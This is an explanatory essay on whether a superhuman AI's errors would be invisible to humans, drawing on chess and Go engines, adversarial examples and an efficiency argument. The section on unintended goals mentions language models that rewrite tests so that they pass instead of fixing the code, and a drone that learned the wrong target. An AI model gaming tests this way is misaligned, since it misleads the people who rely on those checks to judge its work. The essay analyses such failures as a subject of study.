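# Would a Human-Level or Superhuman AI Make Only Mistakes That Humans Cannot See?

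## What the claim says, and the chess engine it is drawn from

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves by searching ahead and scoring the positions it reaches. The best engines have outplayed the best humans since roughly the late 2000s, but they still make mistakes, and a person watching their games can rarely spot them. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) generalize from this. They argue that as a system becomes better than people at a task, people lose the ability to see its errors, so a sufficiently capable AI would make only mistakes that no human can notice.

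Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a careful version of the idea in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an essay that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, plays a move that looks bad to a club player, the club player should look for what he has missed before concluding that the move is a blunder. Yudkowsky and Soares call Carlsen "efficient" relative to the club player, meaning that Carlsen's moves may not be the best possible, but the club player cannot predict any of the ways they fall short.

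The opposing view also starts from chess. The online essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that Stockfish, the most popular engine, beats every human but still misjudges some positions that beginners read correctly. One example is a fortress, where one side has extra material but cannot make progress. The two views agree that the engine wins but disagree about whether humans can see its mistakes. The essay adds that an AI with similar gaps could still defeat humanity in a conflict.

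### How an engine chooses a move

A chess engine builds a tree of legal moves, the replies to each move, the answers to those replies, and so on. The tree grows too fast for any computer to follow it to the end of the game, so the engine stops at some depth and scores the positions there with an evaluation function, usually in hundredths of a pawn. It then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. A move that wins a rook against a careless reply but loses the queen against the best reply therefore counts as losing the queen.

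Stockfish saves time with alpha-beta search. Once it finds one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it already has, it drops that move without examining the other replies. Since version 12, Stockfish's evaluation function has been a small neural network built for speed (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023, *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*).

Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, has a larger network and a more selective search than Stockfish. For any position, the network produces a policy (a probability for each legal move) and a value (an estimate of the result). The engine then runs a series of simulations, called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows moves down the tree, at every step choosing the move with the highest sum of two terms: the average value of the positions already examined beneath that move, and a bonus that is large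 for moves with a high policy probability and few visits. When it reaches a new position, it applies the network there and updates the averages along the path. After the simulations, the engine plays the move with the most visits. This approach needs far fewer positions than Stockfish's. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced AlphaZero, reports 80,000 positions a second for AlphaZero and 70 million for Stockfish.

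AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with the rules and a network with random settings. Training then shifted the policy towards the moves that the search had preferred, and the value towards the actual results of the games. As the network improved, so did the search, which produced better games to learn from. The training used no human games and did not check whether the network had learned what people regard as basic.

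Leela's network plays well even without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) cites an online bot that used only the policy and reached ratings above 2600 in fast games, far better than most amateurs but below the best humans. Search makes the program stronger than the best humans, but a search guided by the network can also overlook moves that the network underrates. In an experiment in *Chess AI* (2021), Leela examined 60 million positions of a puzzle and never found the forced checkmate. It devoted 92.5% of the search to one wrong move, partly because the policy gave that move a probability of 15.8% and the right one only 7.4%. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a similar miss after more than a million positions, where alpha-beta search would typically find the mate almost at once.

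### What an Elo rating measures

Chess players compare their strength with Elo ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. If a win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point, a player rated d points above the opponent has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A gap of 400 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.91. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, put most amateurs between 1000 and 2000 and report that usually fewer than five people in the world are rated above 2800. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives Stockfish's rating as 3700 and the human record, Carlsen's, as 2882. That gap of 818 points gives Stockfish an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−818/400)), or about 0.99. In a hundred games, Carlsen would score about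 one point, most likely from two draws.

That number is only a rough guide to the gap, because engines earn their ratings against other engines and grandmasters earn theirs against other people. Manheim points out in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that a grandmaster who plays an engine might not be able to tell whether it was slightly stronger or overwhelmingly so. Draws also make the gap harder to measure, because they compress the rating scale at the top of chess.

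A more important limit for the question of visible mistakes is that a rating summarises results over many games and doesn't show how good any particular move was. Anderson and colleagues note that this single number predicts results remarkably well but leaves out much about a player's strengths and weaknesses. An engine could score 0.99 against Carlsen and still handle one type of position worse than he does, if such positions are rare or if mishandling them seldom loses the game.

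### Measuring engine errors against the truth

We can no longer learn much about top engines' errors from the results of their games against each other. A forum thread, *Finally LCZero wins Stockfish in 100 games match* (2025), discusses a match with 99 draws and one decisive game, which Stockfish apparently lost on time. Finding mistakes at this level requires a standard that does not depend on who won.

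A tablebase is a database giving the exact result, with best play, of every chess position with few pieces. Programmers build it backwards from positions where the game is over, working out which earlier positions lead to them by force, until every position has a result. Anderson and colleagues define a blunder as a move that worsens this result, for instance by turning a win into a draw. There is no comparable guarantee that the moves an engine chooses are correct. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man made the first free seven-piece tablebase, which revoof announced on the chess site Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. A game starts with 32 pieces, so even this tablebase covers only the final stage.

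Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, ran Leela on every non-trivial position with three or four pieces. They used a strong network, rated 3062 in self-play, and one from early in training, rated 1717, each with and without a search of 400 simulations. The strong network with search made no mistakes on the three-piece positions. There were about 20.6 million four-piece positions, and the counts for the separate endings add up as follows.

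| Four-piece positions | Errors, network alone | Errors, with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early network | 2,061,880 (10%) | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| Strong network | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

The best version thus threw away a win or a draw about once in 29,000 positions. This probably overstates how often an engine errs in such endings in serious play, because 400 simulations is very few. In one position, Leela's top choice was a move that spoiled the win until it had run about 12,000 simulations. Tournament engines can also look up the right move in a tablebase. Haworth's report on a computer championship mentions some 10 million tablebase lookups a second, and one engine without tablebases that lost a drawn six-piece ending. But four-piece endings are close to the simplest chess, and nobody can count the errors in a middlegame.

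Sadmine and colleagues similarly tested Stockfish 15.1 and Leela on endings with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. Searching 400 positions removed a large share of the errors in the endings where they tried it. These figures do not show Stockfish at its best, because the experimenters set its strength to a nominal 2850, and *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) notes that Stockfish's reduced-strength settings add randomness to its choice of moves. Stockfish 15.1 is also several releases old. *Zugwise* (2026), a paper on digitising handwritten scoresheets, already uses Stockfish 19.

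In the test's won endings with queen and rook against a lone pawn, the pawn was under attack in 87% of the positions where Stockfish erred, compared with 57.5% of the positions it played correctly. Sadmine and colleagues remark that human players usually do not miss the chance to take such a pawn. They did not test human players on these positions, and they tested Stockfish's network without search, not the full engine that beats Carlsen. Still, the pattern is at least a reason not to assume that a strong program's errors are all beyond human skill.

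### What "humans cannot see" could mean

Tablebases establish that chess engines make errors, but not whether people could see them. There are three grades of seeing an error. An error is foreseeable if a person can predict it. It is recognisable if a person who is shown the move and what followed can tell that the move was wrong. It is provable if a person can show, without knowing the right answer, that an error occurred.

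Self-play can prove that an engine makes mistakes. With perfect play from the starting position, either the same colour wins every game or every game is a draw. Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, observe that when superhuman programs play themselves, both colours win games. At least one of those games must therefore contain a mistake, even if no human can say on which move. Another way to detect mistakes is to compare an engine's scores for a position and its mirror image, as *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) does with Leela.

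A mistake is visible if it meets any of these grades without help from a stronger system, and invisible otherwise. A tablebase counts as a stronger system because it plays the endings it covers perfectly, so an error that only a tablebase can reveal is invisible. The mates that Leela missed are harder to classify. A person can check a mating sequence move by move, but the error is fully visible only if people could also have found the sequence without a better engine.

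The claim about superhuman AI can be divided into three claims that need different evidence. One is that humans cannot see most of the AI's errors. Experience with chess engines fits this fairly well. Manheim notes that when an engine recommends a move that a top grandmaster considers wrong, people do not conclude that the engine is wrong. A few famous blunders would not refute this claim, because it is only about most errors.

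Yudkowsky and Soares defend the claim that no error is foreseeable. Under this claim, a mistake can surprise everybody and still look plainly wrong a minute later. To refute it, someone has to predict a system's errors reliably, not just guess one correctly.

The claim that no error is visible in any way is far more sweeping. In the discussion under the online essay *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, one reader distinguished errors that humans could recognise during planning from errors they could recognise later, during action. The essay's author replied that he did not expect people to recognise a superintelligence's errors at all. People might still be able to prove an error they cannot recognise, and one proven error would refute the sweeping claim. The self-play results already prove an error by today's superhuman game programs.

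Every version of the claim also depends on which humans it means. A beginner cannot see Carlsen's mistakes, but other grandmasters can find some of them and Stockfish can find more. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* says that most of AlphaZero's moves make sense to experts, and that many of the odd ones do once they have played out a few variations. The same essay predicts, confidently enough to bet life savings on it, that AlphaZero could win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together on one move a day, won a single game. That is probably right, but losing the match would not show that the grandmasters had missed every error, because spotting one bad move afterwards is much easier than avoiding defeat over a whole game. A claim that "humans" cannot see an error has to hold for all of humanity, given time and ordinary tools, since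 the error is visible if even one person can see it.

None of this shows that a human-level system's errors would be invisible to people. If a program only matches people's average performance, some people are better at the task and can catch its mistakes as they would catch a colleague's. It may also reach that average by doing brilliantly on some problems and failing others that most people would get right. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that a moderately stronger chess opponent will still make moves that the weaker player correctly recognizes as blunders. Their argument requires a gap in skill so wide that the weaker player doubts his own analysis instead. Even a superhuman system may not be that far ahead, because "superhuman" means better than the best humans on the usual measure of a task, and such a system can still do worse than a person in particular cases.

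## What counts as a mistake

An action is a mistake only relative to some standard for what the system should have done. A chess move can be judged by whether it preserves the result that perfect play would give, serves the goal the program pursues, does what its designers wanted, would be approved by good human players, or is as good as any program could find in the same computing time. The same move often meets some of these standards and fails others, so whether a superhuman AI makes only mistakes that humans cannot see depends partly on which standard is used.

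### The exact result and the engine's score

Anderson and colleagues judge blunders by the exact result of a position with best play by both sides, although they concede that neither people nor engines can compute it for most positions. In the 2025 blog post *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, apriiori counts a move as an error only if it changes that result, by turning a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

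This is a very coarse measure of play. In a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw is equally correct, however awkward it makes the rest of the game. In a lost position, no move is an error, not even one that allows checkmate on the next turn. The measure could be refined to prefer faster wins and slower losses, but apriiori doubts that this captures the quality of a middlegame move.

Players and engines still rank the drawing moves, because opponents make mistakes. Suppose White has three moves in a drawn position. After the first, any sensible reply holds the draw, so White can expect half a point. After the second, only one reply holds, and Black finds it 60% of the time, so White can expect 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7 points. The third move loses by force, but Black finds the refutation only one time in ten and otherwise loses, so White can expect 0.9 points. By exact result, the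 first two moves are equally correct and the third is a blunder, but the third is the best choice against this opponent. apriiori suspects it is not very uncommon for a theoretically losing move to be better than one that keeps the draw. This is a guess, because nobody can check the exact results outside endgames.

Where the exact result is unknown, analysts usually fall back on an engine's score. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, measure a move by its centipawn loss, the number of hundredths of a pawn that it costs the player:

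min(max(0, score before − score after), 1000)

As a rough guide, they treat a loss below 10 centipawns as level with the engine's own choice, 10 to 50 as a minor inaccuracy, 50 to 100 as a mistake, and anything far above 100 as a blunder. They took their scores from Stockfish 17.1 and acknowledge that the measure is a heuristic. A different engine, or the same one with more time, can give a different loss for the same move. The scale also doesn't account for the opponent. According to apriiori, a top player may plan an opening that loses as much as 30 centipawns because the opponent is unlikely to have prepared for it, and the scale would class that deliberate choice as a minor inaccuracy.

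Mistakes are also hard to identify when the player is the best engine available. An engine's preferred move has a loss of zero by definition, so an engine that grades its own moves with the same search will find no errors. A stronger engine might find some, but people still might not see them.

### Points and wins in Go

A program's objective clearly differs from the observer's measure in Go, a board game in which two players compete for territory by placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. The players count points at the end, but a win by half a point is worth as much as a win by fifty.

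*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) compares errors in 200 games between human professionals, all played since 2016, with errors in 200 games from open computer tournaments. KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, evaluated each position with 1,000 simulations, and a move counted as an error if it lost more than 3 points compared with KataGo's best choice. Over the first 200 moves, the programs had an average error rate of 0.210, about four times the professionals' 0.050.

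The researchers then looked only at contested positions, discarding everything in each game after one side's estimated chance of winning first left the range from 10% to 90%. In the remaining positions, the programs' error rate fell to 0.021, less than half the professionals' rate of 0.044.

Cerioli and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal. One is that many programs maximize the chance of winning, not the margin. Suppose a program is 12 points ahead and has two possible moves. The first keeps the whole lead but leaves a fight on the board, and the program would lose that fight and the game 5% of the time. The second gives up 4 points to end the fight, and the program then wins 99% of the time. Judged by points, the second move is an error because it gives up more than 3, but it wins four more games in every hundred, so the first move is the error when judged by the chance of winning.

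The other reason is that professionals resign hopeless games, but programs often play on. A program that is certain to lose may invade territory where its stones cannot survive, and every such stone adds to its error count. The final margins fit this explanation, with a median of 70.5 points in the computer games and 12.4 in the professional ones.

This is good evidence that the choice of standard can reverse a comparison, but weaker evidence about how often superhuman programs err. The tournament programs ranged from amateur to superhuman strength, so 0.021 is an average over a mixed group. Their games also left the contested range soon after the opening, so the later part of the comparison rests on fewer computer games. The judge was KataGo, which Cerioli and colleagues warn may favour programs built like itself. They also warn that programs of this kind misjudge certain groups of stones,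 a weakness human players have used to beat them.

Slack moves matter most to the question of visible mistakes. A professional who sees the leader give up 4 points can be right about the points but wrong to call the move a mistake. An observer who doesn't know the program's objective will therefore see some mistakes that aren't there. A strange move by a strong program can still be a mistake, though, and the same observer can check whether it made the win safer.

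### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) addresses a related confusion when he answers the objection that machines cannot make mistakes. He discusses a game in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation. Perfect arithmetic would reveal the machine, so a well-programmed one would deliberately give some wrong answers, which would be errors in arithmetic but correct moves in the game.

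Turing then separates errors of functioning from errors of conclusion. An error of functioning happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how it was designed. Philosophers who discuss "abstract machines" ignore such faults, so abstract machines by definition cannot make errors of functioning. An error of conclusion is possible only when someone attaches a meaning to the machine's output. A machine that types a false equation has made an error of conclusion, even if every part worked perfectly. Turing's examples are a machine that repeatedly types "0 = 1" and one that draws general conclusions from observations, a method he says we must expect to give false results occasionally.

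When Stockfish throws away a won endgame, the computer has normally done exactly what its code specifies. The move is an error of conclusion, because people read it as an answer to the question of what to play. Most errors discussed in this debate are errors of conclusion. But Turing's phrase "otherwise than it was designed" has become less clear, because engineers now train networks instead of writing out their behaviour. A trained network can run without any fault and still do something its designers never wanted.

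Turing's distinction also helps when the standard is the best that a computing budget allows. In one won endgame, Leela needed about 12,000 simulations to reject a move that threw away the win. Judged by the exact result, choosing that move at 400 simulations was a mistake. It was not a mistake if the program only has to run as written for the time it has, but by that standard no working program makes mistakes. A more useful standard counts the move as a mistake if another program could have found the right one on the same computer in the same time, without doing worse elsewhere.

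Nobody can calculate that ideal for chess, but people can sometimes see that a program falls short of it, because they can find an improvement that needs little extra computation. If a simple preference for taking an attacked pawn prevented many of the errors that Sadmine and colleagues found in queen-and-rook endings, and caused few new ones, the program's limited computation would do little to excuse those errors.

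### Images that people and networks read differently

The rules of chess and Go settle who won, but no such rules exist for an image classifier, a network that assigns labels to pictures. Researchers have argued for years about whether some of its strangest errors are errors at all. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a well-known case in which a network labelled a photograph of a panda a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence, after the image was changed in a way no person could detect. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples, and for some time most researchers believed that the network was reacting to meaningless noise it had picked up in training.

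*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the network is often responding to a real pattern that helps predict the label. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, and the correct label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[y·f(x)] > 0. It is robust if it stays useful even when an attacker makes the most damaging small change δ to each image, so that E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0. The shape of an animal's ears might be both useful and robust, while a faint pattern spread across the whole picture might be useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so a network will use both kinds of feature.

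They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. For each training picture, they picked a class at random, altered the picture imperceptibly until an existing network assigned it to that class, and gave it that label. To a person, most of the new labels look wrong, such as a dog marked "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they assigned all pictures of a given class to the same wrong class, so that whatever people could see in the pictures consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% right.

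The invisible changes must therefore have carried information that helps classify real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a human phenomenon, since the features are predictive and look like nonsense only because people cannot perceive them. On this view, the network's answer is a reasonable interpretation of evidence that humans miss.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that not all adversarial examples come from useful features. He altered pictures so that they fooled one network while ten others, trained for the same task, still read them correctly. The altered pictures fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for pictures altered by the standard method. A network trained on his pictures learned nothing useful and got only 2.5% of ordinary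 test pictures right, compared with 23.7% under the standard method. These errors are specific to one network and don't reflect a hidden truth about pandas or gibbons. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had only meant that some adversarial examples come from useful features.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar effect without altering any pictures. He trained a model on a completely mislabelled set, and it still did well on the original test, so he treats the relabelling experiment as a special case of learning from errors. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, say there is still no consensus on what causes adversarial examples. They suggest that a major cause may be superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps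 a separate category of "adversarial bugs" for adversarial examples that do not use predictive features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of the features involved are entangled with patterns that people recognize, so they may not be wholly alien.

Even if the features are real, the network has made a mistake by the standard of its designers, who set the task in human terms. They wanted the label "panda" for pictures of pandas, and the altered photograph still shows a panda. The hidden pattern was useful because it normally accompanies gibbons, but the attacker has put it where there is no gibbon. Ilyas and colleagues may well have explained why the network made this mistake.

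The objection has less force where people didn't create the categories. Buckner discusses protein folding, where a network predicts the shape that a chain of amino acids will take. If the network predicts the shape correctly from a pattern that no biologist can perceive, biologists who disagree with the prediction are wrong. Buckner cautions that some patterns that are useful for prediction may be artifacts of the method, as a lens flare is an artifact of a camera. He thinks researchers need a theory to tell such artifacts from real properties of the world.

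The panda example also shows that people can recognize a mistake without seeing its cause, because anyone who looks at the picture and the label can tell that the label is wrong, even though nobody can see the altered pixels. People may even be able to predict some of these errors. Buckner reports an experiment by Zhou and Firestone in which people looked at nonsense images that networks confidently label as objects and guessed which label a computer would give. For most of the images, they chose the correct label at a rate well above chance. They could not predict the labels reliably, but the result counts against the idea that such errors are completely foreign to human perception.

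### Unintended goals and missing abilities

A military drone that shoots a child may have aimed at a soldier and missed, in which case it took a wrong step towards the intended goal. But it may instead have learned to shoot people in hats, because the soldiers in its training data wore hats and the civilians didn't. If it shot the child for wearing a hat, it took a competent step towards an unintended goal. This second case comes from Thing of Things' *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, a blog post that uses "goal" as shorthand for whatever training has taught a system to pursue.

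Engineers may not be able to tell the two drones apart from a single shot, but they can with further tests. If they change the child's hat and the drone no longer fires, they have learned something about its goal. Better aim would help the first drone but make the second more dangerous, because the second would hit more of the people it was never meant to shoot.

Thing of Things applies the same idea to language models, the systems behind chatbots. A model asked to fix a program may rewrite the tests so that they pass. It is able to leave the tests alone, but its training rewarded passing tests, not useful code. The post also attributes made-up facts to training, which often rewards a lucky guess and gives nothing for "I don't know". That is plausible as a partial explanation, but a model that guesses a date wrong usually also doesn't know the date, so a single false answer can involve both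 an unintended goal and a lack of ability. A reader of the post objected that any bug in ordinary software also departs from what its makers wanted, and asked what "misalignment" adds. The drone example is probably the best answer, because better aim makes the drone more effective at pursuing the wrong thing, while making an ordinary bug run more efficiently usually has no such effect.

Other failures occur on tasks that nobody built the system to do. Stockfish cannot summarize a newspaper article, and nobody would call that a flaw in its chess. Everyone can see this failure, but it would be a weak argument against the claim about invisible mistakes.

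General-purpose systems make this exemption hard to apply. Pleiss and colleagues asked language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for chess moves and found that all of them proposed illegal moves much more often as positions became less familiar, although the rules are the same in every position. Anyone who knows the rules can recognize such an error. It would matter little if the models were only meant to write text, but their makers offer them for almost any task that users can describe. Defenders of a general system therefore cannot excuse every embarrassing failure by saying that the task doesn't count. Such failures also fit the view that machine intelligence can be strange, strong at hard tasks and weak at easy ones.

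### When the claim is true by definition

If mistakes are judged by the exact result of the game, self-play already refutes the claim that no error is visible in any way. The claim that people cannot see most errors remains plausible, since they can rarely establish the exact result outside simple endings. This standard does not settle whether people can foresee any of the errors.

If mistakes are judged against the system's own objective, much depends on how we know that objective. An observer who infers it entirely from behaviour can always find some goal that the behaviour served perfectly. The system then makes no mistakes by definition, so it is trivially true that it makes no visible ones. In games, the rules fix the objective in advance. A slack move in Go, which gives up points but keeps the win, is not a mistake by this standard, but a move that throws away a won game is, and people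 may recognize it from what follows.

The claim that humans could not see the AI's mistakes is weakest when mistakes are judged against the designers' intentions. People know roughly what they asked for, and they can see that a drone shot the wrong person without matching its skill. Getting better at an unintended goal does not make the result look more like the intended one. It could still be true that no error is foreseeable, since perhaps nobody would have guessed that hats mattered. People may also miss errors if they never look at the results, for instance if no one reads the rewritten tests.

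The way a definition of "mistake" treats human judgement can settle the question in either direction. If a mistake is whatever competent people would call wrong once they knew the facts, then people can recognise every mistake, and the claim that an AI would make only mistakes humans cannot see holds only if the AI makes none. If a person who disagrees with a stronger system must always have missed something, then no observation could count as a visible mistake. A club player who disagrees with Carlsen about an odd move is usually wrong, but if the club player can show a forced checkmate, move by move, Carlsen has blundered.

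For the computing budget, the undemanding reading again means that no working program makes mistakes. On the demanding reading, most mistakes are probably invisible to people, because the usual way to show that a better program would have found the move is to build one. People can still see a mistake when the improvement is simple enough for them to find and test on their own.

The definition of "superhuman" can also make the claim true automatically. If the word means better than every human in every case, including at finding the system's own errors, then a person who caught an error the system had missed would only show that the system was not superhuman. In the ordinary sense of the word, a superhuman system can still make a mistake that a person sees, so the claim can turn out to be wrong.

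## The argument that humans cannot predict a stronger system's errors

The usual argument that people cannot predict a stronger system's errors is that anyone who could predict an error would know something the system could have used to avoid it. If the system can do all the reasoning that the person can, it should already have avoided the error.

Yudkowsky set out this argument on Arbital, a website of crowdsourced explanations of mathematics and AI. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* gives the definitions, and the site's index, *By Editor*, lists that page under his name. The page is undated but probably comes from the mid-2010s, because a companion page uses a 2015 program as its example of a modern chess engine.

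### Two kinds of efficiency

An agent is efficient relative to a person, as Carlsen is to the club player, if within some domain it never makes a real error that the person can systematically predict. Yudkowsky divides this into epistemic and instrumental efficiency. An agent is epistemically efficient if the person cannot predict any directional bias in its estimates, such as a tendency to guess too high. It is instrumentally efficient if its strategy always achieves at least as much utility, or expected utility, as the best strategy the person can think of. Utility here measures how well an outcome satisfies the agent's own preferences, so a strategy that people dislike can still be efficient.

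Yudkowsky gives the example of estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence might not know the exact number, and since the number has more than fifty digits, its estimate will almost certainly be wrong. But we shouldn't expect the estimate to be 10% too high. If our reasoning led us to expect that, the superintelligence could follow the same reasoning and lower its estimate.

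For actions, he uses an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone says this AI would trade with humans because trade would yield a million paperclips, and a listener thinks of a plan that would yield two million. Arbital concludes that the AI will not trade, or that if it does, either the listener's plan had a hidden flaw or trade was worth more than it seemed. The listener still can't be confident that the AI will follow the two-million plan, because it may have found a better one.

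Efficiency is different from being superhuman. A perfect tic-tac-toe program is efficient relative to everyone because nobody can improve on its moves. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* mentions in its list of ability levels that such a program isn't superhuman, since people can play tic-tac-toe perfectly too. A chess program can be superhuman without being efficient if it beats every human but still makes a few errors that people can predict.

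### Stock prices and the time machine

Yudkowsky's main analogy is with the efficient-markets hypothesis, the view that the prices of heavily traded assets already reflect what people know. He says that nobody can reliably predict 10% changes over one month in the share prices of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. If many traders expected a $100 share to reach $110, they would buy it now, and their buying would raise the price until the bargain disappeared. Share prices can still be wrong and sometimes correct sharply. Yudkowsky denies only that people can reliably predict those corrections.

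The word "reliably" matters because a bad prediction method can look good for a long time. Some traders sell options, which in a simple case means collecting a regular fee for promising to cover someone else's rare, large loss. Suppose a seller has a 99% chance of earning $1 each month and a 1% chance of losing $99. The average profit is zero, but the chance of getting through 50 months without a loss is 0.99^50, or about 60%, so most such sellers would seem to have beaten the market. Someone who claims to have found a predictable flaw in a strong AI likewise needs enough cases to rule out luck.

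The analogy is weaker on how errors get corrected. A trader who notices that a price is too low can profit by buying, which helps correct the price. Yudkowsky himself points out that companies don't work this way. Investors may know for years that a chief executive is making a mistake, but the mistake continues because they cannot make money by correcting it. The share price often jumps when the company fires the executive. The market's estimate of a company's value can therefore be efficient even when the company's decisions are not.

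A chess engine resembles the company more than the market. A spectator who sees that the engine is about to play a bad move could bet against it, but the bet would change the odds and not the move. Markets also don't choose strategies. Yudkowsky notes that nobody has found a way to spend a hundred million dollars on a well-traded market and get back a design for a nuclear plant that no human could improve. So the market analogy supports the idea that an estimate can be wrong without being predictably wrong, but it gives little reason to think that any particular AI makes only errors that humans can't predict.

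Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* illustrates instrumental efficiency with a machine that looks into the future to see how many paperclips would result from each possible action, then outputs the action that leads to the most. The metaphor is meant to stop people from treating a paperclip-making AI as a person. Someone who imagines a mind may imagine persuading it that humans are useful trading partners, but the time machine's output depends only on which future contains the most paperclips.

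According to the page, the time machine is more powerful than any real superintelligence, since it could find a 4096-bit encryption key at once by seeing which answer works. That ability also means it never makes errors, so it is a poor model of how a real system errs. An efficient agent can be wrong all the time, as long as the person watching can't predict in which direction.

### Why better information rules out a predictable bias

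A short piece of probability theory makes the argument exact. Let X be the true number of hydrogen atoms in a star, let G be everything the system knows, and let H be everything the person knows. Suppose that G includes all of H. The system's estimate is

A = E[X | G]

which is the average of the possible values of X, weighted by how probable each is given G. The person's best estimate is E[X | H]. The person can also work out what the system will answer on average, which is E[A | H].

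These two averages are equal. If we divide a set of cases into small groups, average within each group, and then average the groups according to their probability, we get the same number as when we average all the cases at once. In symbols,

E[A | H] = E[E[X | G] | H] = E[X | H]

and therefore

E[X − A | H] = 0.

On everything the person knows, the system's expected error is zero. The person has no reason to adjust the estimate up or down.

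For example, suppose a star is equally likely to contain 2, 4, 6 or 12 units of hydrogen. The person knows only this, and so estimates the average, 6. The system also has a measurement that shows whether the star contains one of the two smaller amounts or one of the two larger ones, but not which of the two. It therefore estimates 3 if the amount is 2 or 4, and 9 if it is 6 or 12.

| True amount | System's estimate | System's error (truth − estimate) | Person's error (truth − estimate) |
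|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | −1 | −4 |
| 4 | 3 | +1 | −2 |
| 6 | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| 12 | 9 | +3 | +6 |

The system's four errors add up to zero, as the equation requires. Its average squared error is (1 + 1 + 9 + 9)/4 = 5, compared with (16 + 4 + 0 + 36)/4 = 14 for the person. The person is exactly right about the star with 6 units, where the system is off by 3, but cannot know beforehand that they are looking at that star. Hearing the system's answer doesn't help. If the answer is 9, the truth is equally likely to be 6 or 12, so the person cannot tell whether 9 is too high or too low.

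But the system is wrong about every star, and the person can prove this before anyone takes another measurement, because no star on the list has 3 or 9 units. The person can even predict that an estimate of 9 will be off by exactly 3. Once a better telescope shows that the star has 6 units, anyone can see that the estimate was too high. The telescope's reading was not part of G, so the equation doesn't apply to what people learn from it.

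If the standard is the best use of the available evidence, it is fair to defend the system by saying that an average was never meant as an exact count and that the system made the best estimate possible with its information. People can still see that the estimate differs from the truth. The equation rules out a predictable bias, but showing that people could never recognise an error afterwards, or prove that one occurred, requires another argument.

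A similar result holds for actions. Let U(a) be the utility that action a will produce, and suppose that the system chooses the action a* with the highest expected utility given G. If the person uses H to propose another action b that the system could also take, then E[U(a*) | G] is at least E[U(b) | G]. Averaging over whatever the person doesn't know gives

E[U(a*) − U(b) | H] ≥ 0.

The person therefore can't expect b to do better, although b may turn out better. If a system picks a treatment with an 80% chance of success over one with a 70% chance, and the treatment fails, the patient's doctors may later discover that the other treatment would have worked.

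### When people can predict the bias

The derivation depends on several assumptions, one of which is that the person has no information that the system lacks. Suppose the person in the example has learned from a colleague that the star is not the one with 12 units. The remaining errors are −1, +1 and −3, which average −1, so the person can now predict that the system's guess will be too high on average. If the system's guess is 9, the person knows that the answer is 6.

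A person who knows a fact that the system lacks can sometimes predict its error, however intelligent the system is, because thinking harder does not supply a fact that is missing from the evidence. A patient who has secretly stopped taking a medicine may correctly predict that a diagnostic program will overestimate how well the medicine is working. A defender of the argument can reply that the program would do as well as anyone if it were told. That is a reasonable claim about the program's reasoning, but the patient can still predict its actual error.

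The derivation also assumes that the system calculates the conditional expectation correctly, which chess engines never do outside simple positions. Nothing on a chessboard is hidden, and the position determines the result under best play, so a program that made full use of this information would calculate the result exactly and never make an error. Apart from hardware faults, every error an engine makes in judging a position comes from limited computation or from mistakes in its programming or training. An engine that satisfied the equation would make no errors, so the equation can't explain why people should find an engine's errors unpredictable.

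For chess, the argument must instead assume that whatever the engine's shortcuts leave out, a human player would also leave out or be unable to use. This may be true of most positions but not all. Stockfish's trouble with loose pawns in queen-and-rook endings may come from a shortcut that a person could notice.

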